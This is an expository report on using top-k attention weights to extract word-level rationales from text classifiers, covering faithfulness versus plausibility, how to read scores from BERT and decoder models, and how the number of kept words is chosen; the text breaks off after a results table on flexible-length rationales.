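# Top-k attention as a baseline for extracting rationales from text, and why it can mislead

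## Background on attention, rationales and faithful explanation

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a label and its probability but no reason for it. Someone who has to rely on the label may want to see which words decided it. Top-k attention is a common method for this and takes little computation. While making a prediction, many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each position in the text counts in a later step. Top-k attention ranks the words by these weights and presents the k highest, perhaps the top 20% of the words in a review, as the reason for the label. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline, a simple method that more elaborate ones should beat.

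### Rationales and attribution methods

In this report, a rationale is a set of words from an input text that someone offers as the reason for a model's prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, required a rationale to be short and to lead to nearly the same prediction on its own as the full text. In their example, a beer reviewer gave the beer's look five stars, and the rationale for that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Whoever runs top-k attention can keep the rationale short by choosing a small k, but the method does not ensure that the selected words lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text.

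Software cuts a text into tokens before the model processes it. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The difference between words and tokens matters when we read off scores, but not for the ideas in this section.

An attribution method is any procedure that gives each input word an importance score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) formally defines an attribution vector as one real number for each of the $d$ input features, and a rationale as a subset of $\{1, \ldots, d\}$ without scores. Attributions are usually turned into a rationale with the top-k rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring features. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) likewise describes the top-k tokens as what researchers typically take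 for the rationale. Because the rule discards the scores, the reader cannot tell a word that scored far above the rest from one that barely made the cut.

Attribution methods differ in where they get their scores. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts them into families:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how far the output moves.
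- Gradient scores measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's input vector.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random selections of words many times over and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions; the coefficients of that linear model are the scores.
- Shapley methods average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.
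- Attention methods use the weights that the model has already computed in making its prediction.

Giving each word a single score limits what an explanation can show, whichever family of methods produces the scores. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which a claim and a piece of evidence both mention "Rodney", and the match between the two mentions supports the verdict. Two separate scores can mark both words as important, but they cannot show that the words mattered because they matched.

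### How attention works in a simple classifier

Attention was first used in neural language processing for translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector for each source word and had the model compute a new weighted sum of those vectors for every word it produced. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 17.82 to 26.75 on an English-to-French test set.

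A classifier needs only one such sum because it produces only one output. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the standard design in *Attention is not Explanation*, and it works as follows for a review of $T$ words.

An encoder first turns the words into vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_T$, one for each position. A small scoring function then maps each vector to a single number $e_t$. In a common version $e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t)$, where the model learns $v$ and $W$ in training; tasks that come with a question add a term for the question. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

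$$a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(e_s)}$$

Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to 1. The model then forms a summary vector, the weighted sum of the position vectors, and passes it to an output layer with parameters $\theta$:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns the result into a probability. The output layer receives nothing except $c$.

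For example, suppose the four words in the review "a truly wonderful film" have scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are roughly 1, 2.7, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 26.5, so the weights are about 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. The vector at "wonderful" gets more than seven times the weight of the vectors at "truly" and "film", although its score is only two points higher. With k set to 1, top-k attention returns "wonderful" as the rationale.

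The scoring parameters start from arbitrary values, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Usually the only training signal is whether the final label was right, so there are no labels for which words should receive weight.

Most current language models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer repeats this operation many times. The encoder in that paper has six layers, each with eight attention "heads", and in every head each position computes its own weights over all positions of the layer below. One input therefore produces 48 square tables of weights, while the simple classifier produces a single list.

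Attention weights multiply the vectors $h_t$, whose contents depend on the encoder. In the simplest encoder that Jain and Wallace tested, $h_t$ depends only on the word at position $t$, so "good" gets the same vector in "good film" and in "not a good film". Most encoders produce contextual representations, which are vectors that combine information about the word at a position with information from other words. The encoder in Bahdanau and colleagues' translator is a recurrent network, which processes words one after another and carries a running state along. It passes over the sentence once in each direction and joins the two states at each position, so each vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby. Transformers also produce contextual representations, since every attention layer mixes information across positions. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues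 (2020) note in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the vector at one position may encode information from any or all of the other tokens in the text.

### Why attention became a popular explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues already used the weights to inspect their model. They plotted them as a grid, with English source words along one side, French output along the other, and each cell shaded by its weight. The pattern made linguistic sense. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the noun comes first, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", skipping the two adjectives before it. A bilingual reader can check such a grid because they know which words correspond. A sentiment label corresponds to no particular word of the review, so someone inspecting a sentiment classifier's weights can only judge whether they look sensible.

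The habit still spread to classifiers, in part because the model already computes the weights, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. LIME, by contrast, needs a large batch of additional predictions for each explanation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that it took around ten minutes to explain one prediction from a large image network. Attention weights also sum to 1, which makes it tempting to treat them as shares of responsibility, and they are easy to show as a heatmap, with darker shading behind words of higher weight.

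Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues as typical of the view that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They also give an example of how persuasive a heatmap can be. A classifier gives a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention falls heavily on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Almost anyone would conclude that "waste" decided the prediction. Jain and Wallace dispute that inference, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute much of their case against it. Researchers kept using attention as an explanation despite this disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists the attention map as the most-cited candidate for transformers, but warns that the model's output does not determine a single set of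 weights.

Lei and colleagues had used attention as a baseline even before that dispute. They compared it with their own early select-then-predict model, in which one network picks words and a second network sees only those. They trained an attention classifier on the same beer reviews, took the words it weighted most heavily, and counted how many were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about the aspect in question. For the beer's appearance, 80.6% of the words selected by attention were in those sentences, against 96.3% for their best selector, with 13% and 14% of the text selected respectively. Attention therefore usually found the right part of the review, but the count could not establish whether the classifier had used those words.

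### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, or would have marked the same words themselves. It is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two, and they invented a system to show how much they can differ.

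For each prediction, a system could show users a heatmap that highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, and they would make better decisions as a result. The explanations would seem successful in a study that measured only how well people worked with the system, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction.

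An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This explanation is implausible, but it describes the classifier fairly well, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Highlighting "God" or "belief" would have been far more plausible but would have hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

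Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one, and its true basis may be something no annotator would mark. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human-marked rationales, likewise say that agreement with the human marks measures plausibility and cannot establish that the model relied on those words. By that standard, the 80.6% in the beer reviews is a plausibility score.

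Confusing plausibility with faithfulness does most harm when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none. The same concern has since been raised about language models that explain their predictions in prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the prediction was wrong.

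Faithfulness, however, is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model's reasoning diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and consider it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples. They would rather know how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others. A heatmap also relies on the assumption that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that assumption, and Sun's two mentions of "Rodney" are a clear counterexample.

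The degree of faithfulness has proved hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues compared three established measures and showed that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Without dismissing the notion of faithfulness, they argue that its general definition leaves choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original, and that whoever reports a score has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

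## Reading one attention score per word from a model

Top-k attention needs one score per word, but most models do not produce one. The standard version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often use for classification, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head produces a square table of weights. A ten-word sentence can take up 13 positions once BERT has split a rarer word in two and added two tokens of its own. That makes 144 tables of 169 weights, or 24,336 numbers. Anyone extracting a rationale has to reduce these to ten scores, and different ways of doing so can rank different words highest.

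Suppose a BERT classifier labels the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving" as positive, and one way of reading its attention gives the following invented scores.

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb | and | moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | .06 | .14 | .12 | .02 | .09 | .03 | .24 | .05 | .13 |

The scores add up to .90, and the remaining .10 is on the two tokens that BERT added. "Superb" scores highest, followed by "drags", "moving" and "but". "Drags" scores high even though it counts against a positive label, because attention weights are never negative and so cannot mark a word as evidence for the other side. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, tried to get signed scores by leaving out the softmax. With the usual way of combining layers and heads, many of the resulting explanations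 contained only negative scores.

### Recurrent classifiers

A recurrent classifier of the kind Jain and Wallace studied requires the fewest decisions. Its single attention layer gives each position one weight, so there is no layer, head or attending position to choose. Running the classifier on the text produces these weights, which serve as the scores.

For their attention baseline, DeYoung and colleagues ran BERT over the text, passed its vectors to an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and used an attention layer to combine the LSTM's states into one vector. The scores come only from that last attention layer, not from BERT's own 144 attention tables. The LSTM also let them process texts longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. For two datasets with texts of well over 1,000 tokens, they replaced BERT with GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors.

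If the model is built on BERT, a position may hold only a piece of a word, so the pieces need to be joined to get one weight per word. Otherwise the weights are ready to use. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a comparison of attribution methods, uses the raw weights of an LSTM model directly, but for a transformer it first combines the weights across layers with a method called attention rollout.

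### BERT-type classifiers

BERT places a classification token in front of every text and a separator token after it. The classifier computes the label from the final vector at the classification token. Jain and colleagues extract word scores from such a model as follows:

1. Take the second-to-last layer.
2. In each head, keep only the weights that the classification token gives to the other positions.
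3. Discard the weights on special tokens.
4. Add up the weights of the pieces that make up a word.
5. Average the result over the heads.

Let $A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$ be the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the score of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in w} A^{(L-1,h)}_{\text{cls},\,j}$$

where cls is the position of the classification token and $j$ runs over the pieces of $w$. The scores for "The plot drags" follow this recipe. Each step has alternatives, and some of them would change the ranking.

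The classification token is the natural choice of attending position because the label depends on its final vector. In the last layer it is the only defensible choice, because the classifier discards the vectors produced from the other positions' weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) makes this point for a single-layer model. In earlier layers the other positions also matter, since the classification token can take in their contents in later layers. Jain and colleagues' recipe therefore captures only one of several routes by which a word can affect the label.

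**Layer.** Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, read the last layer instead of the second-to-last. They also sum over heads where Jain and colleagues average, but this doesn't change the rationale because, as Mylonas and colleagues point out, a sum and an average put the words in the same order.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* considers both the average and the maximum over heads, and the two can rank words differently. Suppose that all 12 heads give "superb" .24, while one head gives "drags" .60 and the other eleven give it about .10. "Drags" then ranks below "superb" by the average (.14) but above it by the maximum (.60). Averaging hides a head that concentrates on one word, whereas under the maximum a single head sets the word's score, even if the classifier makes little use of that head. Averaging is convenient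 because the scores, including those of the special tokens, still sum to 1.

**Special tokens.** If the .10 in the example all fell on the separator, the separator would rank fifth, ahead of "acting". A separator in a rationale is useless to a reader, so it makes sense to drop it, which leaves the order of the words unchanged. The separator can still influence that order if some heads give it more weight than others. A head that puts .90 of its weight on the separator has only .10 left for the words, so it barely affects their average scores. Rescaling each head's word weights to sum to 1 before averaging would give that head as much influence as any other and could change the ranking.

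**Word pieces.** BERT's tokenizer splits "superb" into two pieces with weights of .15 and .09, and the recipe adds them to get .24. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the maximum instead, which would give "superb" .15, just ahead of "drags" at .14. The mean would give it .12, behind "drags" and "moving" and level with "but", so a two-word rationale would no longer include it. Each of these rules favours some words over others. The sum raises the scores of words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces, such as names and misspellings, and the mean lowers a word's score if one of its pieces gets little weight.

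### Decoder language models

GPT-2, Llama and most other models that generate text are decoders. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, because the model is trained to predict the next token without access to it. To classify a review with such a model, a user typically asks for the sentiment, gives the text, and ends the prompt with a cue such as "Sentiment:". The model then predicts the next word.

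Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, evaluate top-k attention on seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They average the attention over all layers and heads and keep the top 20% of tokens. They acknowledge that particular layers or heads might show more detail. They do not specify which position the attention comes from or how they treat special tokens, so anyone repeating the procedure from the paper has to decide both.

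A decoder has no classification token at the front, and one would be useless there, since the first position sees only itself. The closest equivalent is the last position of the prompt, whose final vector the model uses to predict the label. With $n$ for that position, averaging over all layers and heads gives token $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{n,\,j}$$

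This last position is outside the review, as are the words of the instruction, which also receive some of the weight. An extraction has to exclude both, as it does special tokens.

Another option is to add up the attention a token receives from every position in the text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 models on 850 documents with a score that pools, over all heads, the attention each token receives. In a decoder, a plain sum over attending positions favors early words because more positions can attend to them. If each of ten tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93, while the tenth receives only 0.1. The first token thus scores 29 times as high as the last, although no position gave it more weight than any other visible token. Reading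 the weights from the last position alone avoids this bias, but the first token may still act as an attention sink and draw a lot of weight despite carrying little content. If the model adds no start token, that weight falls on a real word.

One-way attention also changes what information each word's vector can contain. In BERT, the vector at "plot" can contain information about "superb". In a decoder, it can contain information only about "The plot" and anything earlier in the prompt, while the vector at "moving" may draw on the whole sentence. Weight on a late word is therefore harder to attribute to that word alone than weight on an early word.

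How a tokenizer splits words matters more outside English. Basu and Chakraborty report that GPT-2 needs about 8 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, and nearly 11 times as many for Chinese. They argue that such fine splitting dilutes the scores of individual tokens, which is a good reason to join each word's pieces before ranking. But the amount of splitting did not by itself predict how faithful the rationales were in a given language.

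### How much the choice changes the result

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) compared averaging attention over the last layer's heads with averaging it over all layers and heads. They used GPT-2 to predict the next word and another transformer to translate German into English. They first trained both models to handle incomplete contexts, then added words in order of attention until the model made the same prediction as with the full context. The length of each rationale therefore depended on how many words the model needed, whereas top-k attention fixes the length in advance.

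| Test | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences: tokens needed | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Template sentences: rationales without any distractor words | 13% | 2% |
| Story passages: tokens needed | 54.6 | 48.7 |
| Story passages: overlap with human rationales (IOU) | .15 | .20 |
| Story passages: agreement with human rationales (F1) | .25 | .28 |
| Translation: top source word agrees with human alignment | 59% | 66% |
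| Translation: stray words per rationale, English side | 2.41 | 0.80 |

IOU is the number of words that two rationales share, divided by the number that appear in either. The stray words come from an unrelated sentence pair that the researchers joined to the one under test. Averaging all layers did better on most of these measures, and clearly better on stray words in translation. The exception was the template sentences, which contained an irrelevant digression, such as a remark about a dream between the mention of Japan and a request for its capital. All-layer rationales for these sentences were shorter but almost always included some of the digression. Last-layer rationales avoided it more often, but still in only 13% of cases. These results give some support to averaging all layers in a decoder, but not for every purpose.

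Mylonas and colleagues counted the ways to read attention scores from BERT-type models. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, do the same with the layers, and extract the scores from the resulting table in four ways. With 12 layers and 12 heads, that makes $14 \times 14 \times 4 = 784$ readings of the same weights. Their method tries them all on each input and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness measure, which removes tokens one at a time and compares the change in the prediction with the token's rank. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the average score rose from .246 with the usual reading (average the heads and the layers, then read from the classification token) to .636. A gain was certain because the method selects on the measure it reports, but the size of the gain shows how much the readings differ.

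Agreement with human highlights is a more independent check, since it was not used to select the readings. Mylonas and colleagues scored each reading, up to a maximum of 1, by how high it ranked the words that annotators had marked. Choosing one reading per dataset raised the score from .411 to .510 on the sentence pairs, but only from .366 to .374 on hate speech. Choosing a new reading for every input lowered it from .554 to .511 on abstracts about cancer. The usual options were best more often than any others, but in less than half of cases. Averaging was the best choice for layers in 36% of cases and for heads in 27%, and reading from the classification token was best in 43%. With so many readings available, someone who tries several and shows the one that looks right can make almost any classifier seem sensible, so the method should be fixed before anyone looks at the highlights.

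The best layer also depends on the task. Stevens and Su trained BERT and two variants to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needs editing, then compared the models' attention with professional editors' changes. Early layers picked out misspelled words better than superfluous phrases, which fits the common view that those layers deal mostly with individual words. SciBERT, a variant trained on academic papers, detected sentences with spelling errors better than BERT did (an F1 score of 86.8 against 82.1). Its last layer ranked the misspelled word lower than BERT's did, although its earlier layers attended strongly to the errors. Stevens and Su suggest that SciBERT had already detected the errors in those earlier layers, and that its later layers attended to the separator because they had no further processing to do. If they are right, reading attention only from the last layer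 misses evidence that the model used earlier.

Mihaila's experiment shows why human highlights cannot settle which reading to use. Mihaila trained a small network to predict the highlights from BERT's last-layer attention weights and tested it on a type of task not included in its training. On film reviews, weights from the classification token to the words gave an F1 score of .397, compared with .269 for weights in the opposite direction. On hate speech, the opposite direction scored higher, .503 to .484. But in the last layer, weights from the words to the classification token only affect vectors that the classifier discards, so they can match human highlights without playing any part in the model's answer.

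*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that depend on surrounding context, covering 50 linguistic phenomena in four models. It finds that a head's average attention to a relation between words does not necessarily show whether the head helps the model translate correctly. Picking the head whose heatmap looks most sensible is therefore a poor strategy. *RCStat* (2025) instead computes a statistic for every head in every layer (672 heads in the Llama model it examines) and uses only the highest-ranked heads to attribute a generated passage to parts of the prompt. This avoids choosing by eye, but the attribution then depends on whether the statistic identifies the heads that matter.

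## Choosing how many words to keep and cutting the text

Once every word has a score, someone has to decide how many words to keep. The usual choice is a fixed share of the text, and the rest of the procedure is then mechanical:

1. Count the words in the text, $n$. If the input also contains a question or an instruction, leave it out of the count.
2. Multiply $n$ by the rationale length $r$ and round to the nearest whole number, but keep at least one word: $k = \max(1, \mathrm{round}(r \cdot n))$.
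3. Sort the words by score, highest first, and keep the first $k$.
4. Put the kept words back in the order of the text.

When words tie for the last place in the rationale, a rule is needed to choose between them, such as preferring the earlier word. Rounding makes the actual share of words kept vary in short texts. At a nominal 20%, the rationale is one word of a seven-word sentence (14%) but two words of an eight-word sentence (25%).

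The sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving" has ten words, so a rationale length of 20% gives $k = 2$. The two highest-scoring words are "superb" (.24) and "drags" (.14), so the rationale, in text order, is "drags, superb". A reader sees one word for a positive label and one against it, and may wonder why the classifier chose positive. Raising the length to 30% adds "moving" (.13), which had missed the cutoff by .01. Two of the three words are now favorable, although the model and its scores are the same.

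### Where the percentage comes from

The share of words to keep is usually based on human annotations. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the rationales that people marked in it. Their test measures how much a prediction changes when they remove as many words as a person would typically have marked. They concede that they had to pick some threshold to turn scores into a rationale, and they also averaged their measures over several lengths. Jain and colleagues round the human average to the nearest ten percent and use 20% for datasets without human rationales.

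| Dataset | Average text (words) | Human average | Length used | Words kept in an average text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 17 | none | 20% | 3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 30 | none | 20% | 6 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 297 | 18% | 20% | 59 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 349 | 10% | 10% | 35 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 728 | 31% | 30% | 218 |

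The average share of text that people mark depends heavily on their instructions. The 31% for Movies comes from the test reviews, for which DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence. The average is 9% in the training reviews, whose annotators did not have to be exhaustive. Depending on which average is used, the same rounding rule would therefore keep 30% or 10% of a review, or about 218 or 73 words.

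The average also depends on how much text surrounds the evidence. Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts of the clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues' version uses full articles, which average nearly 4,800 words, and the human rationales cover about 1.3% of the text. The share also varies widely between texts in the same dataset. The longest human rationale in the Movies test set covers 91% of its review.

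Other researchers fix the number of words instead of the share. Mihaila rounds the average length of the human rationales in each dataset to a whole number of tokens, which gives 3 for film-review sentences, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judgements of grammaticality. A fixed count does not vary with the length of the text, and 15 tokens may be an entire sentence. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that kept 1 or 2 words, 5 or 10, or 6, and one that set the number at 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Because these numbers differ so much, results from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same attribution method.

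*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested how well people could predict the labels of film reviews from rationales of five different lengths. The shortest rationales mostly did not work best. They came from a model trained to select words, not from attention scores, but the result is still a reason not to lower $k$ just to make rationales shorter.

### Separate words or a continuous passage

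Top-k attention treats each word independently, so the kept words may come from anywhere in the text. Jain and colleagues also tried a contiguous rule, which keeps the unbroken run of $k$ words with the highest total score. If $s_t$ is the score of the word at position $t$, the run starts at the position

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i} \sum_{t=i}^{i+k-1} s_t$$

In the running example, the adjacent pair with the highest total score is "superb and" (.29), and the best run of three is "superb and moving" (.42). The top-k rule always scores at least as high because it picks the $k$ highest-scoring words wherever they appear. Here its totals are .38 for two words and .51 for three. The run of three is easier to read and sounds like a reason for a positive review, but it includes "and", which scores only .05, and leaves out "drags", which has the second-highest score in the sentence. Someone who saw only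 this run would not learn that the classifier also gave a good deal of attention to a complaint about the plot.

Whether the selected text is separate words or passages seems to matter little for a classifier. Jain and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the words that attention had selected. Its F1 score was .03 higher with separate words than with passages on AG News and .01 higher on Movies. Passages were .02 better on Evidence Inference, and there was no difference on the other two datasets.

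Human readers showed a clearer preference for passages over separate words. The researchers took rationales from their best systems for 100 texts per dataset and showed each one to three people, who guessed the label and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. On MultiRC, passages scored 3.68 for readability and separate words scored 2.50. On Movies, the scores were closer (3.88 and 3.63), and readers guessed the label correctly from 92% of the passages and 87% of the sets of separate words.

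In the same study, readers shown random passages from the film reviews guessed correctly 84% of the time, compared with 65% for random separate words. A passage that makes up 30% of a review will usually reveal the reviewer's opinion wherever it begins, so readers' success with long passages is weak evidence that the attention scores identified the right passage.

### Problems with a fixed share

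Keeping a fixed share of words ignores how the scores are distributed. Suppose that in another ten-word sentence one word has a score of .80 and no other word has more than .03. At 20% the rationale still has two words, and the second only fills the quota. If instead all ten words score between .08 and .10, the rationale again has two words, though they score barely higher than the other eight. Kamp and colleagues make a similar criticism of fixed values of $k$, which can exclude words that score almost as high as the selected ones and include words that score far lower.

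The opposite problem occurs when the evidence takes up more words than the share allows. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give the example "It's just incredibly dull". At 20%, attention selects only "incredibly", which would fit a rave review equally well. When they raised the limit to 40% and let the length and the scoring method vary, the rationale became "incredibly dull".

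Setting the length from human annotations is also a problem because a model may use less of the text than people do. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on a few words from message headers, while a person asked to justify the same label might have marked several sentences. Using the average human length can make rationales look more like the ones people would give, but it does not show how many words the model used. It also brings human judgement into tests of faithfulness, where Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to avoid it.

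The choice of $k$ affects comparisons between attribution methods as well. Kamp and colleagues measured agreement by giving each word that at least one method selects a relevance equal to the share of methods that select it, and then averaging over those words. For two methods this works out as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \text{IOU}}{2}$$

where IOU measures the overlap between the two selections, as before. Agreement is .5 if the selections have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It tends to rise with $k$ for a trivial reason. Two random selections of $k$ words from $n$ have $k^2/n$ words in common on average, so at a length of 20% a fifth of each selection also appears in the other, and at 50% half of it does.

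Kamp and colleagues applied the measure to six gradient and perturbation methods, though not to attention. The model was a small version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At low values of $k$, LIME and a Shapley method agreed particularly well with each other and came closer than the gradient methods to the words people had marked. The gradient methods needed a larger $k$ to come similarly close. A study that reports only one value of $k$ may therefore favor some methods.

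The first of two simple remedies is to keep every word that scores above a set threshold, such as .1, which in the running example would select "drags", "but", "superb" and "moving". But attention weights sum to 1, so scores shrink as texts get longer, and in a 500-word review perhaps no word would reach .1.

The second remedy, which Jain and colleagues tried, is to set one total number of words to keep across the whole dataset. Each text first gets a minimum number of words, and the rest are the highest-scoring remaining words from any text. This lets some texts have longer rationales, but it probably favors short texts, whose words have higher weights on average. When attention selected separate words, this method changed the second classifier's F1 score by about half a point or less on the four datasets with a usable result. The researchers kept the simpler rule of selecting a fixed share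 of each text's words.

### Letting the length vary from text to text

Kamp and colleagues instead derive the number of words from the pattern of scores within each text. Their rule keeps a word if it scores higher than both its neighbors and higher than the text's average, which is .09 in the running example. "Drags" and "superb" pass both tests. "But" (.12) is above the average but scores lower than its neighbor "drags", so the rule treats the two as one signal and keeps only "drags". "Acting" scores higher than both its neighbors but only equals the average, so the rule drops it. "Moving" has no neighbor on its right, so whether the rule keeps it depends on how the software treats the end of a sentence.

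The inputs averaged 21 tokens, and the rule kept between 4.5 and 7.3 of them on average, depending on the attribution method. Annotators had marked 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, the rule raised agreement with other methods by only .01 and .02 for the two gradient methods that gained most, and it gave no gain over fixed values above 5. The rule is more useful where no human rationales exist, because it gives a plausible length without them.

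A year later, the same researchers tested the rule more strictly in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024). They shuffled each method's scores within every text and measured how well the real scores agreed with the shuffled ones. A method should agree with other methods better than with a shuffled copy of itself. Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods that had gained from the rule, failed this test against all five others. It had kept 7.3 tokens per text, and longer selections overlap more by chance.

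They corrected this by comparing each peak with the average of the positive scores only, which reduced the selection for Integrated Gradients to about 3.5 tokens. All six methods then passed. This correction would not help with attention, because attention weights are never negative and so the average of the positive scores is the same as the average of all the scores.

The 2024 study also tested whether methods that select different words still select the same phrases. In two-word noun phrases such as "the ships", one gradient method almost always chose the noun, while another chose "the" about half the time. The researchers divided the sentences into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. Average agreement with the original peak rule rose from .61 for tokens to .69 for phrases, and overlap, measured by IOU, rose from 22% to 38%.

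Kamp and colleagues compared these figures with chance levels of .54 and .57, and concluded that phrases improve agreement by more than chance would. But they calculated those levels for a fixed selection of 4 tokens, and the peak rule selects more. Their shuffled scores, which reflect the actual number of selected tokens, average about .58 for tokens and .66 for phrases. Against these scores, agreement exceeds chance by only about .03 in both cases, so most of the apparent gain from phrases disappears. Phrases may still be a sensible unit to show to readers. Kamp and colleagues also note that choosing a modifier instead of the word it modifies could matter much more in other tasks. In a film review, for example, "not" and "good" are not interchangeable.

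Chrysostomou and Aletras choose the length by testing the model itself. Given the scores for a text, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its output probabilities.
2. Mask the highest-scoring word, run the model again, and measure how far the probabilities have moved.
3. Mask the two highest-scoring words, then the three highest, and so on up to a maximum length.
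4. Keep the number of words at which the output moved furthest.

The procedure doesn't always choose the longest rationale, because masking another word can move the prediction back toward the original. Suppose the classifier gives the running example a .90 probability of being positive. Masking "superb" might lower this to .55, also masking "drags" might raise it to .70, and masking "moving" as well might lower it to .40. With these invented probabilities, the procedure would keep only "superb" if the maximum were two words, but all three words if the maximum were three. The choice of maximum can therefore still affect the rationale. In their main experiments, Chrysostomou and Aletras set the maximum to the fixed lengths that Jain and colleagues had used, so the procedure could shorten rationales but not lengthen them.

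The table shows how the method changed rationales made of separate words selected by attention. The lengths are averages over all the scoring methods that were tested. The last two columns give the score with a flexible length divided by the score with the fixed length, so values above 1 favor the flexible length. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed. The last column is for the opposite test, in which the model sees only the rationale, and higher values mean that the prediction changes less.

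| Dataset | Fixed length | Flexible length | Comprehensiveness ratio | Rationale-only ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 16% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| AG News | 20% | 16% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 15% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

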